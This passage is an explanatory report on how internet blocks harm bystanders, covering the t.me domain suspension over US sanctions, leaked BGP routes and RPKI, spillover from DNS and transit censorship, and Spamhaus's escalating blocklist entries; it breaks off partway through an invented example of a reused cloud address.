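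Earlier that day the US Treasury had imposed sanctions on First VPN Service, which it accused of selling ransomware gangs a way to hide their attacks. The company's entry in *Sanctions List Search*, the database of the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), lists four domains and a Telegram channel, t.me/FirstVPNService, as its websites. The registry could not remove a single channel, so it suspended t.me, which the channel shared with every other Telegram link.

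#### Who decided

It is not quite clear whether the US government asked for the suspension. Meduza's *U.S. Treasury sanctions on a VPN service knocked out Telegram’s short-link domain* (2026) reports that it did, based on a comment that a Telegram channel's author got from Identity Digital, the American company that runs the technical side of .me. But the registry said that the hold was "due to OFAC compliance", according to Domain Name Wire's *Telegram’s t.me domain suspended, leading to outages* (2026). In a later statement, in TechRadar's *US sanctions on rogue VPN accidentally break Telegram's short links worldwide*, the registry said that First VPN had come under sanctions, that its infrastructure included a channel on t.me, and that the registry had suspended the domain "accordingly". The statement doesn't mention a request, so the registry probably read the sanctions list and decided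 for itself.

The sanctions rules push companies towards such decisions. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* (2026), Americans must block any property of a sanctioned party that they control, and OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, without having to prove fault. The registry is mostly a partnership between two American companies, Identity Digital and GoDaddy. It risked a penalty if it did too little, while most of the harm from doing too much fell on Telegram and its users. Still, t.me belonged to Telegram, and OFAC had sanctioned neither the company nor the domain.

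Nobody seems to have warned Telegram. Its founder, Pavel Durov, publicly asked the registry on X why the links had stopped working. Telegram had adopted t.me because of a partnership with the registry, so the registry should have known whom to contact.

#### What broke, and for how long

The app kept working, and so did telegram.me, an older domain for the same links. The billion people reported as affected are roughly all of Telegram's users, not just those who clicked on a dead link. Businesses and media outlets with t.me links in advertisements, QR codes and printed material were hurt most. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Домен Telegram t.me заблокировали по ошибке?* (2026), Vladimir Zykov, who heads a Russian association of social media users, said that people might think a channel had closed, search for it by hand and end up at a fake. Telegram suggested using telegram.me, but that could not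 fix links already in print.

Kasyanov (2026), in *Короткий домен Telegram t.me вновь стал доступен по всему миру*, found the links working again at 16:15 Moscow time (13:15 UTC) on 14 July, a little over 17 hours after the outage began. TechRadar puts the outage at about 19 hours. Stored DNS answers could explain the difference.

The outage ended after Telegram removed the First VPN material and confirmed this to the registry, which thanked it for its "prompt cooperation". Telegram may have acted faster because its links were down. But the registry could have made the same request first and suspended the domain only if Telegram refused.

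The hold had little effect on First VPN. A police operation led by Europol had already taken down three of its domains in May. The hold disabled every t.me link for most of a day, but anyone with the Telegram app could still reach the one channel the registry was concerned about. The channel was presumably also reachable through telegram.me, which is in the same registry but was not on the sanctions list.

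### What an hour of checking would have shown

The quickest way to check whether a domain is shared is to compare the address in the complaint with the domain in the proposed order. If the address has an extra part before the domain (other than www) or after a slash, other people may be using the rest of the domain. The Public Suffix List, which browser makers use to tell where one owner's names end and another's begin, includes many domains under which the public can get subdomains. The list is incomplete and does not cover services like t.me, where users have pages.

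ICE could have found other people's sites under mooo.com with a web search. Checking each seized domain against the evidence for it would probably have caught the error too, since the evidence can hardly have concerned tens of thousands of personal pages. The judge who signed the warrant could have asked, without any technical knowledge, whether anyone else used the domains on the list.

Microsoft could have read on No-IP's own website that the service had millions of users. An hour would have been enough to see that the plan depended on servers that would take longer to build. Microsoft could then have moved one little-used domain first and checked that innocent names still worked before moving the other 22. The judge in Nevada could have asked how many names the 23 domains contained, how many queries they received and whether Microsoft had tested its servers at that load. After the outage,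 EFF similarly advised telling innocent intermediaries in advance and having the necessary infrastructure ready.

The .me registry had the easiest check to make, because the slash in t.me/FirstVPNService showed that the listing concerned one page. It also had time to act, since the sanctions list is marked as updated at 10:03 a.m. on 13 July, presumably Washington time, about six hours before t.me went down. A formal opinion from OFAC on whether the rules required a hold might have taken days, but the registry could have asked Telegram that afternoon to delete the channel.

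## Keeping a national block from spreading abroad

Unlike the suspension of t.me, a block by internet providers is meant to affect only their own customers, but it can also reach people abroad. In the best-known case, an attempt to block YouTube in Pakistan in 2008 diverted YouTube's traffic around the world for more than two hours.

### YouTube, 24 February 2008

Pakistan's government ordered providers to block YouTube because of a video it considered offensive. *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a comment published the same day, describes filtering the site's three IP addresses as the obvious method. Pakistan Telecom instead created its own route for the whole range around them, 208.65.153.0/24. *YouTube Hijacked* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008) says this was apparently a black hole, a route that discards traffic, inside the company's network and at first affected only Pakistan.

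Pakistan Telecom then announced the route to PCCW Global, a company that connected it to the rest of the internet. PCCW passed the route on to other networks without checking whether the address range belonged to Pakistan Telecom, as CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* explains. BGP does not do this check automatically.

Other networks already had a correct route to YouTube, which was announcing 208.65.152.0/22. That range runs from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255 and so includes the website's addresses. But when two ranges contain the same address, a router uses the more specific one, meaning the one that fixes more of the address's leading bits. The first two numbers, 208.65, take up 16 bits. The /22 also fixes the first six bits of the third number, 100110, which leaves four possible values:

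| Third number | In binary | In YouTube's /22 | In Pakistan Telecom's /24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 10011000 | Yes | No |
| 153 | 10011001 | Yes | Yes |
| 154 | 10011010 | Yes | No |
| 155 | 10011011 | Yes | No |

The address 208.65.153.238 matches the /22 on 22 bits and the /24 on 24 bits, so routers choose the /24, the longer match. They apply this rule before they compare path lengths, so even a network directly connected to YouTube would have sent its YouTube traffic to Pakistan if it had received the /24.

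RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs what followed. RIPE NCC is the internet address registry for Europe and the Middle East, and it records the routes that networks around the world receive.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24, and PCCW passes it on | Routers worldwide send YouTube's traffic to Pakistan; within two minutes the route has spread as far as it will |
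| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | The ranges are now equally specific, so routers decide by other rules, such as the shortest path, and Pakistan Telecom still attracts some of the traffic |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces two halves of the range, 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 | Every router that receives these sends the traffic to YouTube |
| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's network number appears an extra time in the path of its route | The path looks longer, so more routers choose YouTube's /24 |
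| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws the routes that Pakistan Telecom originated | The diversion ends |

YouTube's two /25s, announced at 20:18, were too small for most networks to accept, so they did not end the outage. Of the networks that report to RIPE NCC, 112 received YouTube's /22 and 105 received the /24, but only 21 received the /25 that contained the website's addresses. Announcing anything smaller would not have helped, so a full recovery depended on PCCW, which acted 54 minutes after YouTube's first countermeasure.

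PCCW's remedy also went further than necessary, because it withdrew every route that Pakistan Telecom originated, including the legitimate ones. PCCW did continue to carry other Pakistani networks' routes through Pakistan Telecom. RIPE NCC's records cover routes, not traffic, so they cannot show how many people lost access to YouTube.

### Signed route records

Similar leaks have happened since. During the military coup in Myanmar in February 2021, a provider there carried out a blocking order by announcing Twitter's address range 104.244.42.0/24 as its own. The route leaked at an internet exchange, where networks connect to one another, and disrupted Twitter around the region, according to *When Local Blocks Go Global* (2026), by Doug Madory of the network-monitoring company Kentik.

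A system called RPKI can stop many such leaks. The holder of an address range can publish a signed record that gives the number of the network allowed to announce the range and the smallest piece of it that network may announce. Other networks compare incoming routes with these records. A route is valid if it matches a record, invalid if a record covers its range but none matches the route, and "not found" if no record covers its range. Networks that use the system reject invalid routes but accept "not found" ones, because otherwise they would lose contact with much of the internet.

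If RPKI had been in use in 2008, YouTube could have published a record for its /22 that named its own network, number 36561. Pakistan Telecom's /24 would then have been invalid, because it came from network 17557. But if the record had allowed nothing smaller than the /22, YouTube's emergency /24 would have been invalid too. A company that wants to respond with smaller ranges has to authorise them in advance.

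Internet Society's *Did someone try to hijack Twitter* pointed out that Twitter had no signed records at the time of the Myanmar leak. Twitter created them afterwards. On 28 March 2022, during the crackdown on independent media that followed the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian provider RTComm announced the same /24 for 45 minutes. Both leaks hit this range because Twitter's domain name resolved to addresses in it, according to Internet Society's *Lesson Learned* (2022). The Russian route did not spread far, and Kentik's *BGP hijack of Twitter by Russian ISP* (2022) credits Twitter's new record. Villemez's *Twitter Outage Analysis* (2022) found that some users could not reach Twitter for nearly 45 minutes but most users outside Europe noticed nothing.

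The two leaks came from providers with different neighbours, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test RPKI. Two announcements by the Myanmar provider allow a closer comparison, though a very small one. A few days after the Twitter leak, it announced another range, which did have a signed record. Three monitored networks picked up that route, compared with five for Twitter's.

Later cases fit the same pattern. When Iraq blocked Telegram in August 2023, a government network leaked the false route. In *Iraq Blocks Telegram, Leaks Blackhole BGP Routes*, Madory (2023) attributed the limited disruption to Telegram's signed records, although he later called this only the likely reason. In 2024 a Brazilian provider leaked its block of X (formerly Twitter), but other networks filtered out the route almost completely and hardly anyone noticed.

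### India's block of Telegram, June 2026

On 16 June 2026 India ordered a block on Telegram until 22 June because groups were using the app to sell what they said were leaked papers for a medical school entrance exam. One provider, Airtel, seems to have dropped Telegram's packets on its own routers, according to *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101* (Bhatia, 2026). Another provider, Rcom, instead began announcing Telegram's IP ranges as its own at 07:17 UTC, and these routes leaked abroad.

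Telegram had signed records for all its ranges, and most international carriers rejected the false routes. Only 1.6% of the networks that supply Kentik with routing data saw the false route for one of the main ranges. But FLAG, which linked Rcom to the wider internet, accepted the false routes, as did the Indian carrier Tata. A small part of Telegram's worldwide traffic went to India and disappeared there.

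Telegram responded as YouTube had, by announcing smaller ranges, and the traffic recovered. At 16:14 UTC Rcom began announcing those smaller ranges too, and the traffic disappeared again. Bhatia, a network engineer, could still see some of the false routes at 20:17 UTC, 13 hours after the first one. The leak was far narrower than the one in 2008 but lasted much longer.

Bhatia thinks an engineer probably added Telegram's ranges by mistake to a list of routes that Rcom announces to other networks. He argues that someone who wanted to cut off Telegram abroad would have made the routes appear to come from Telegram's own network, so that the routes would pass the RPKI check. Madory sees the announcement of the smaller ranges as a clear sign of intent, but he too doubts that Rcom wanted the routes to leave India. Both can be right if Rcom meant to divert its own customers' traffic and leaked the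 routes by accident.

The rule about specific ranges may also explain why Rcom announced the smaller ones. Once Telegram's new routes reached Rcom, Rcom's routers would have started delivering customers' traffic to Telegram again, undoing the block. The best defence against a leak can therefore undo the domestic block, and a provider ordered to block a service is likely to respond by announcing the smaller ranges itself.

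An official who orders a block can avoid this contest by requiring providers to drop the packets on their own routers, as Airtel seems to have done. A provider that does use a BGP route to spread the block through its network can attach the standard "no-export" tag so that its routers don't announce the route to other networks. Somebody should also watch the public records of BGP routes when the block begins, since a leak can spread fully within two minutes.

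### How far signed records protect bystanders

In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 37.7% had no record and 2.0% were invalid, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China then signed records for most of its routes, raising its coverage from 4% in April to 81% in July. By 26 July, records covered 65.58% of IPv4 ranges worldwide, according to figures from the network company Hurricane Electric cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). About a third of ranges therefore still lack this protection if a block against them leaks.

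For ranges with records, the protection depends on which carriers reject invalid routes. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* attributes this limited spread mainly to the largest backbone companies, whose decisions affect all the networks that depend on them. The same filtering would hinder anyone trying to use BGP for a deliberate worldwide shutdown.

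RPKI checks only the network listed as a route's starting point. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes a campaign that exploited this between July and October 2026. The false routes listed the real Chinese carriers as their starting points but contained a fake link further along the path, so the check did not flag them. One snapshot contained 1,294 such routes for China Mobile's address ranges. A newer kind of record, ASPA, lets networks check the path as well, but only 2.54% of networks had published one by July. This weakness matters less for accidental leaks, because a provider obeying a blocking order has no obvious reason to disguise its route.

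### Forged DNS answers

A national DNS filter can misdirect foreign users even when every route is correct. China's filter inspects DNS queries that cross its networks and answers queries for banned names with a false address. The forged answer usually arrives before the real one, and an ordinary resolver accepts the first answer that appears valid. The filter also answers queries from abroad, so a foreign resolver can receive a false address when it contacts a name server in China.

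*Assessing the Privacy Benefits of Domain Name Encryption* (2019) measured this spillover while removing bad data from a larger study. The researchers looked up domains from outside China. For those with name servers in China, they sent extra queries to see whether a forged answer arrived before the real one. They found forged answers for more than 21,000 China-based domains. They checked which answers were real by comparing the later ones with lookups made inside China. Foreign visitors were apparently getting false addresses for domains that people in China could look up correctly.

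The figure covers only the domains in the study and does not show how many foreigners tried to visit them. The errors are hard to spot because China's filter gives real addresses that belong to foreign organisations, most often Facebook, Twitter and the hosting company SoftLayer in this study. Some other countries' filters reply that the name does not exist or give a private address that cannot work on the public internet.

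Forged answers can also reach people whose traffic never enters China. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) summarises work by GFWatch, a monitoring project that found forged answers stored in public resolvers such as Google's and Cloudflare's. The resolvers can then give these answers to all their users. GFWatch compares answers from inside and outside China, and resolver operators can use its list of forged addresses to remove false records.

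Routing leaks can corrupt lookups too. On 20 June 2025, false routes to eight of the DNS root servers sent queries from some systems to unauthorised servers for 90 minutes, according to Root Server Operators (2025). It is not clear that a blocking order caused this.

### Foreign traffic through filtered networks

A network's filters may also apply its own country's blocks to traffic passing between other countries. *Towards a Comprehensive Understanding of Russian Transit Censorship* (Ortwein, Bock and Levin) looked for this in 18 countries around Russia. From machines in the United States, Sydney and Tokyo, the researchers sent requests for facebook.com, which Russia blocks, to every IP address assigned to those countries. The machines at those addresses did not need to host Facebook or even reply, because a Russian blocking notice would show that a filter along the route had reacted to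 the name.

They received such notices for addresses in nine countries, including Lithuania and South Korea, and traced the filtering to at least seven Russian networks. One network, Miranda-Media, blocked requests to about 16,000 addresses in Ukraine, and another blocked requests to more than 7,000 in Georgia. Vimpelcom's filtering affected addresses in eight countries, but no more than 1,000 in any one of them.

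Ortwein and colleagues link the number of Russian networks filtering Ukrainian traffic to Russia's rerouting of connections in occupied Ukraine through its own infrastructure. Users there may have been intended targets, so the Ukrainian figure may not reflect accidental spillover. Otherwise, the results probably understate the problem, because the method missed filters that drop packets silently and tested few of the possible paths. The researchers saw filtering in all nine countries when testing from the United States, but in only three when testing from Sydney and Tokyo.

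In August 2024, users across Central Asia complained that YouTube was working badly while Russia was reportedly slowing it down, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Russia's "Internet Isolation" Strikes Central Asia* (2024). The effects may reach further than Russia's neighbours. In *1-800-Censorship*, Lipphardt, Tashiro and Fontugne (2025) used OONI data from February 2025 to look for popular pages that were blocked in Russian networks and in a foreign network connected to them, but not elsewhere in that foreign country. They found suspected cases in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan.

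Acharya, Chakravarty and Gosain (2018) report a much larger figure in *Few Throats to Choke*, which models the paths from networks around the world to popular websites. Of the 332,742 paths that crossed Chinese networks, 306,874 (92.25%) started outside China. This figure estimates exposure to blocking, but the model does not test whether anyone filters the traffic on those paths. The model also counts a small foreign company's network the same as a Chinese carrier with millions of customers, so the share of affected users could be far lower.

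RPKI does not help here because the routes are genuine. The filtering network can exempt traffic that both starts and ends abroad, or place its filters where its domestic customers connect. That is harder in Russia, where some providers leave the filtering to the larger networks that carry their traffic. A foreign provider can also buy a connection that avoids the filtering network, if one is available.

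## Listing and delisting addresses on a blocklist

A blocklist can operate without the backing of a government or court. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation founded in 1998, publishes addresses it considers abusive, and mail servers around the world refuse messages from them. In a few disputes it has also listed addresses that sent no spam, and mail then stopped getting through for the owner's other customers or contacts.

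### One lookup

Mail servers check Spamhaus through the DNS. When a machine at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message, the receiving server reverses the four numbers, adds the list's domain and looks up 99.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org, as the email vendor egressif explains. The reversal matches the order used in the DNS, where the most general part of a name comes last.

Spamhaus answers a mail server's query with 127.0.0.2 if the address is on its main list, and with NXDOMAIN, the usual reply for a name that does not exist, if the address is on none of its lists. Addresses beginning with 127 never lead to another machine, so Spamhaus can use them as codes for its different lists. If the address is listed, the mail server can refuse the message, put it in the spam folder or treat the listing as one warning sign among several.

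A carelessly configured mail server can block legitimate mail even when the blocklist has no wrong entries. Bird's *Spamhaus’ Crackdown on Abusers* notes that Spamhaus does not allow free queries through public resolvers such as Google's. It answers them with an error code, and a server that treats every answer as a listing would refuse all its incoming mail.

The name zen.spamhaus.org combines several lists, which differ in what they contain and in how an address gets on and off.

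| List | What it contains | How an address gets on | How it gets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBL (Spamhaus Blocklist) | Addresses and ranges that spammers and other abusers control or use; 30,000 to 40,000 entries | Researchers investigate and add it | The network's owner fixes the problem and asks for removal |
| CSS | Addresses that send suspicious mail | Automatically, after several detections | It normally expires three days after the last detection; the mail server's administrator can remove it sooner, within limits |
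| XBL (Exploits Blocklist) | Single addresses of hacked or infected machines | Automatically, on signs of compromise | Through Spamhaus's lookup page |
| PBL (Policy Blocklist) | Home and office ranges that should not deliver mail directly | The network's owner or Spamhaus adds the range | A user can exclude an address if the network's policy allows it |
| DROP | Ranges that criminals have hijacked or leased; a tiny part of the SBL | Researchers add it | As for the SBL |

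The PBL is by far the largest. According to Spamhaus' *Policy Blocklist (PBL)*, the list covers more than 1.4 billion addresses, almost 40% of the IPv4 addresses in use on the public internet, and these addresses are "not necessarily 'bad'". Most people whose addresses are listed never notice, because they send mail through their provider's server. The number of addresses on a blocklist is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

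DROP has the harshest effect, because firewalls and routers use it to discard all traffic, not just mail. Spamhaus is therefore more careful with it. Its *Frequently asked questions* rules out listing any range that belongs to a legitimate network, even if the network has passed the range on to confirmed spammers.

Someone who wants to contest an entry may have little information about why the address was listed. Spamhaus provides no sample messages for CSS entries, and Spamhaus' *Exploits Blocklist (XBL)* explains that Spamhaus keeps the exact criteria secret so that criminals cannot avoid them. SBL entries do come with a public explanation, but only the network's owner can get one removed, so a customer whose mail bounces has to persuade a provider to act when it may have ignored Spamhaus for months.

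### Who decides on the block

Spamhaus lets each mail provider decide how to treat a listed address, and many providers could make an exception for a sender they trust, so no single party decides whether the address is blocked.

In practice, Spamhaus holds most of the power because so many mail servers apply its entries automatically. In 2011 it said that almost three-quarters of networks used the SBL to filter mail. Spamhaus also goes beyond giving opinions about addresses by telling networks that they must enforce rules against abuse if they want to exchange mail with its users.

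Goodell (2022), in *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet*, argues that this split between publishing and enforcing makes "extortionate behaviour" possible, partly because mail server operators do not answer to their own users for the list's policies. A list that blocks too much wanted mail should in theory lose subscribers, but the recipient may never learn that a server refused a message. The sender gets the error notice but has no contract with the list or the recipient's provider. The split also complicates claims for compensation, as in the email marketer e360's 2006 lawsuit against Spamhaus.

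### Widening an entry

If a provider does nothing about an abusive customer, a list operator can extend the entry to addresses the customer does not use. A message in *williams spamhaus blacklist*, a 2003 discussion among network engineers, describes the usual steps. The operator first lists the single address, then the smallest registered range around it, then all the provider's addresses, and finally the mail servers of the company that connects the provider to the internet. The writer did not speak for Spamhaus, but Spamhaus has a similar policy today. If a provider ignores listings for a long time, or claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back, Spamhaus may list the provider's own equipment, larger address ranges or the provider's entire network.

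An invented example shows why blocklisting a provider's whole address range can push it to drop an abusive customer. The abuser pays the provider €2,000 a month, and 200 ordinary customers pay €100 each. If the blocklist covers only the abuser's address, the provider can give the abuser another one and lose nothing. If it covers the whole range, and more than 20 ordinary customers leave because their mail bounces, the provider loses more revenue than the abuser brings in.

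All the pressure in this example comes from bystanders. Escalation should therefore work best on providers with many honest customers and worst on "bulletproof" hosts, which advertise that they ignore complaints and have few honest customers to lose. To reach such a host, a blocklist operator has to put pressure on the companies that connect it to the internet, and most of their customers have nothing to do with the abuse.

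Spamhaus justifies escalation as protection for its users. That is a good reason when a provider keeps moving a spammer within one range, since the next spam will probably come from a neighbouring address, but it does not justify listing addresses the spammer cannot use. *Policy in Action* (Stith, 2024), a talk by Spamhaus's industry liaison, describes escalation as rare and a last resort for providers that fail to fix a problem, lie about it or do not respond.

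### nic.at, 2007

In spring 2007 the Rock Phish phishing gang began using Austrian domains after the Hong Kong registry started removing its names. The Register's *Austrian domain registrar 'aids' phishers* (2007) reported that one researcher had counted 69 .at domains in about two months. The gang's web and name servers ran on hacked machines and changed IP addresses quickly. In *Richtlinien gegen Phishing-Domains*, Weimer (2007) concluded that nobody could stop the gang by acting against IP addresses or internet providers, leaving the domain names as the remaining target.

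Spamhaus asked nic.at, the .at registry, to delete the domains, and sent people to Vienna. On 13 June it listed a nic.at range of 256 addresses for "knowingly providing services to spammers". In its public explanation, Spamhaus named six domains that were still in use, the oldest first seen eight weeks earlier. It said that other registries shut such domains down as soon as someone reported them.

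nic.at replied that it had no legal right to do so. In Wein, in *„Phishing Domains“ and nic.at*, a talk by one of its managers, the registry argued that the domains themselves were harmless. The gang used meaningless names such as gifof.at and put the bank's name in a long subdomain in front. Austria's Supreme Court had held that nic.at was not responsible for the content of websites, and some phishing pages sat on innocent people's hacked sites. nic.at would withdraw a domain if it received proof that the owner's details were false. It suggested to the researcher that an undeliverable registered letter might do, at his own expense.

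Each side had a point. A phishing site does most of its damage within days, so proof by registered letter was too slow. But a registry that deletes domain names without legal authority is liable to their owners, and Spamhaus was asking nic.at to take that risk on the word of a private organisation.

nic.at found that most of its email to domain owners and registrars no longer arrived. It switched to new addresses, and Spamhaus listed those within hours, according to a Vienna reader's account in Carothers (2007), in *Blocklists & Politics*. The blocking ended on 21 June, after eight days. Spamhaus left a symbolic entry in place, for an address that no mail server used, to show that it still considered nic.at a supporter of spam.

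Spamhaus and nic.at disagree about whether the pressure worked. Spamhaus's *Ongoing abuse problems at Nic.at and DENIC* (2015) says that nic.at reported the domains suspended on the day of the listing. nic.at said in 2007 that it had not removed any domains and that the hosting companies had finally acted. Steve Linford, Spamhaus's chief executive at the time, said that many names had been suspended but that some were reportedly still live at nic.at, with only registrars and hosts keeping the websites down. His account is closer to nic.at's than to Spamhaus's later one, and the listing lasted eight days, which is hard to reconcile with nic.at having complied on the first day.

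The pressure probably failed because only nic.at can register .at names, so it could not lose customers to a competitor. Wein reports broad public support for nic.at's position, and the association of Austrian internet providers warned its members about Spamhaus's "overreaction". nic.at did start telling registrars about complaints, passing hidden contact details to people who reported phishing, and accepting reports at a special address. But it still did not accept an owner's use of a name as grounds for deleting it.

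Spamhaus was complaining about the same refusal in 2015, when criminals were using .at names to control infected computers. By then it was also recommending rules like those of Russia's registry, which let registrars suspend a name at the request of an organisation that the registry has designated as competent. Such rules deal with nic.at's legal objection without anyone having to block the registry's mail.

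### A2B and CyberBunker, 2011 to 2013

A2B Internet, a small Dutch company, sold connections to other networks, including Grafix. Grafix connected CB3ROB, also known as CyberBunker, and CB3ROB connected a Chinese hosting company called IDEAR4BUSINESS. Spamhaus said IDEAR4BUSINESS hosted spammers and sold counterfeit watches.

On 21 June 2011 Spamhaus listed a single A2B address, which belonged to a router on the path to these customers. On 6 October it extended the entry to the surrounding /21, which has 2,048 addresses, and the customers in this range could no longer send email. A2B's owner, Bais (2012), says in the talk *The Spamhaus story* that they were in a different data centre, in Alkmaar, and had no connection with spam.

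Bais says he wrote to Spamhaus twice within a day of the first listing and got one unhelpful reply. The October entry still gave "No response" as a reason. He also says that the final complaint was about a website advertised by text message, and that Spamhaus rejected his offer to discard all traffic to that site.

Spamhaus' *Dutch ISP Attempts False Police Report* (2011) gives a different account, in which Spamhaus notified A2B several times between June and October and A2B refused to act. Bais allegedly answered that the Chinese government partly owned the hosting company, that selling replicas was legal in China, and that Spamhaus could seek a court order in Germany. Spamhaus also says that Bais managed network operations for Grafix, so he was closer to CyberBunker than A2B's place in the chain suggests.

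If Spamhaus quoted him correctly, A2B did respond, and the real complaint was that it had refused. A2B had known about the problem for more than three months, but it stopped carrying CyberBunker's traffic only on the day after Spamhaus expanded the listing. Spamhaus then removed the entry. This is good evidence that a broader listing can get a provider to act when a narrow one does not.

The effect on CyberBunker was much smaller. It stayed reachable because Grafix had other connections and CyberBunker was also linked to a Dutch internet exchange. Spamhaus confirmed a week later that both CyberBunker and the abuse were still online. The action that left A2B's customers without email had removed only one of several routes to CyberBunker. A host would run out of routes if enough companies refused to connect it, but each company's customers might have to lose their email first.

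Bais reported Spamhaus to the police for extortion and asked it to list only offending addresses in future. Linford refused, saying that the policy had not changed in over ten years and that any network wanting to send mail to Spamhaus's users had to respect it. Bais also objected that an address that sends no spam does not belong on a spam list. This objection is practical as well as moral, because refusing mail from such an address does not protect a mail server's users.

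A Spamhaus member told Krebs on Security (2013) that about a year earlier the group had found illegal pharmacies and machines controlling infected computers at CyberBunker's addresses. Spamhaus listed the addresses and again complained to the companies connecting CyberBunker to the internet.

In March 2013 someone began flooding Spamhaus's website with traffic. Spamhaus turned to Cloudflare on 18 March, when the flood was about 10 gigabits per second. It soon reached 85 and then grew much larger, according to *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet*, by Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince. He had a commercial reason to choose that title, but the court that later tried the case also found that the attacks had endangered the working of the internet and many people and companies, SecurityWeek reported. In 2016 the court sentenced Sven Olaf Kamphuis, who ran CB3ROB, to 240 days in prison, of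 which 185 were suspended and 55 he had already spent in custody. DutchNews' *Dutch hacker found guilty of 2013 cyber attack but won’t be jailed* (2016) notes that he did not attend the trial and has repeatedly denied involvement.

### Listing a whole network

A blocklist entry can cover a wide range of addresses and still spare bystanders. Stith, who gives only Spamhaus's side, describes how Spamhaus traced a bulletproof host called RDP.monster to a French company, Stellar Group, which had been hiding behind a man in Belgium who owned the network on paper. When Stellar Group leased a new /24 from a Bulgarian address broker, Spamhaus put all 256 addresses on DROP before seeing any abuse from them, because Stellar Group held them. This is riskier than waiting for abuse, since a mistake about the owner would cut off an innocent company completely. But if Spamhaus was right, the range had few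 if any legitimate users.

In another of his cases, investigators found thousands of scam domains in a /22 belonging to KDDI, a large Japanese telecoms company. Spamhaus listed only those 1,024 addresses. The scammers kept registering domains, so Spamhaus looked for features the domains had in common and automatically listed new ones that matched. This followed the abuse more closely than escalation, which would have spread the listing to KDDI's other customers.

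UCEPROTECT, another blocklist operator, uses a formula to widen its listings. Its first level lists single addresses, its second lists ranges, and its third lists every address of a network with too many first-level entries. The formula treats all providers alike, so nobody has to decide whether a provider has been dishonest or is just large and slow. But it also lists customers whose provider may be dealing with the abuse.

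UCEPROTECT also charges for faster removal. The fee gives it a reason to list more addresses, especially those of bystanders, who have the most to gain from paying. For years SORBS, an Australian list, required a donation to charity, which was just as unpleasant for the person listed but did not directly reward the operator. Spamhaus removes entries for free and earns money from companies that subscribe to its data. Those companies want to block spam without losing wanted mail, so Spamhaus's income depends at least partly on accuracy.

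The harm from a network-wide entry depends on how mail servers use it. Bais suggests that lists with many unrelated addresses should at most add to a message's spam score. An administrator who follows that advice can still use UCEPROTECT's third level, since a normal message from a listed network would usually get through.

### How accurate the lists are

Deri and Fusco (2023), in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, tested six free firewall blocklists against traffic at an Italian service provider, a northern European university and a Dutch hosting company over three weeks in early 2023. The results do not apply directly to Spamhaus's mail lists, but the study measures several things that list operators rarely publish.

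The study identified attackers independently of the lists by looking for outside machines that contacted at least 128 unused local addresses in a day, which ordinary visitors have no reason to do. The best list, Stratosphere, contained 50.5% of these machines seen at the service provider but only 14.6% of those seen at the university.

The lists overlapped little. Emerging Threats covered 16.4 million addresses, mostly through large ranges, yet included only 978 of Stratosphere's 14,518, or about 7%. An administrator interested only in scanners who added Emerging Threats and a third list, DShield, to Stratosphere would have blocked over 16 million more addresses, while the share of scanners caught at the service provider rose from 50.5% to just 50.9%.

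Mail lists seem to overlap more than the firewall lists do. A study from Gelsenkirchen, summarised in ADMIN-Magazin, found an 80% overlap between Spamhaus and a German list called NiX Spam, which was less than the researchers had expected. Both mail lists cover spam senders, while the firewall lists cover different kinds of attack.

Deri and Fusco also checked the lists for wrong entries. None of the visiting addresses whose traffic showed at most minor problems appeared on any list. This was a large sample, since about 1.3 million outside addresses a day raised no alarm at the service provider. But the test shows only that the lists left out addresses with little or no bad traffic. An address that hundreds of customers share behind a carrier NAT would count as a correct entry if one infected computer sent bad traffic from it. Deri and Fusco did not examine how many listed addresses never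 attacked the networks they monitored.

Like the 2023 study, Spamhaus's claim of "extremely low false positives" doesn't measure how many bystanders a list cuts off. Spamhaus's policy allowed it to list A2B's whole range, so by that standard the entries for customers in Alkmaar were correct. A planner who wants to know how many bystanders were affected needs to count the people who lost mail or access.

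The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how long entries last, though it did not measure this directly. If a list stays the same size and a share c of its lines changes each day, the average entry lasts between 1/c and 2/c days. The estimate is a range because Deri and Fusco counted changed lines, and replacing an entry may count as one change or two. Entries would last about three to six days on Feodo Tracker, where 36% of lines changed daily, 11 to 22 days on Stratosphere (9%), and 100 to 200 days on AlienVault (1%). These averages can hide a few entries that stay for years. In *UCEProtect*, a 2011 mailing-list discussion, one provider complained that UCEPROTECT had listed him for more than two and a half years without showing him an offending message.

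Older entries can still be useful. On a Friday, Stratosphere's list from that Monday caught only 1.4 percentage points fewer scanners than a fresh copy. This supports keeping an entry for several days after the last sign of abuse, as Spamhaus does with CSS, but not for months, when the address may already belong to someone else.

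## Addresses that carry the record of an earlier or fellow user

A bad reputation is attached to the IP address, so it remains after the abuser leaves. A cloud provider may give a spammer's old address to a new customer, or a company may buy or lease addresses that criminals once used. An internet provider may also use carrier-grade NAT to put an abuser and hundreds of other customers behind the same address, so that blocking the abuser blocks all of them.

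### One cloud address from Monday to Thursday

In this invented example, a spammer and then a bakery rent a server from the same cloud company.

| Time | Event | Who could clear the record or avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The spammer gets the address 192.0.2.50 and starts sending | The cloud company, by noticing the spam before a list does |
| Monday, 11:00 | A blocklist detects the spam and lists the address | The cloud company, by closing the account and asking for removal |
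| Monday, 12:00 | The spammer stops and gives up the server | The cloud company, by checking public lists and holding the address back |
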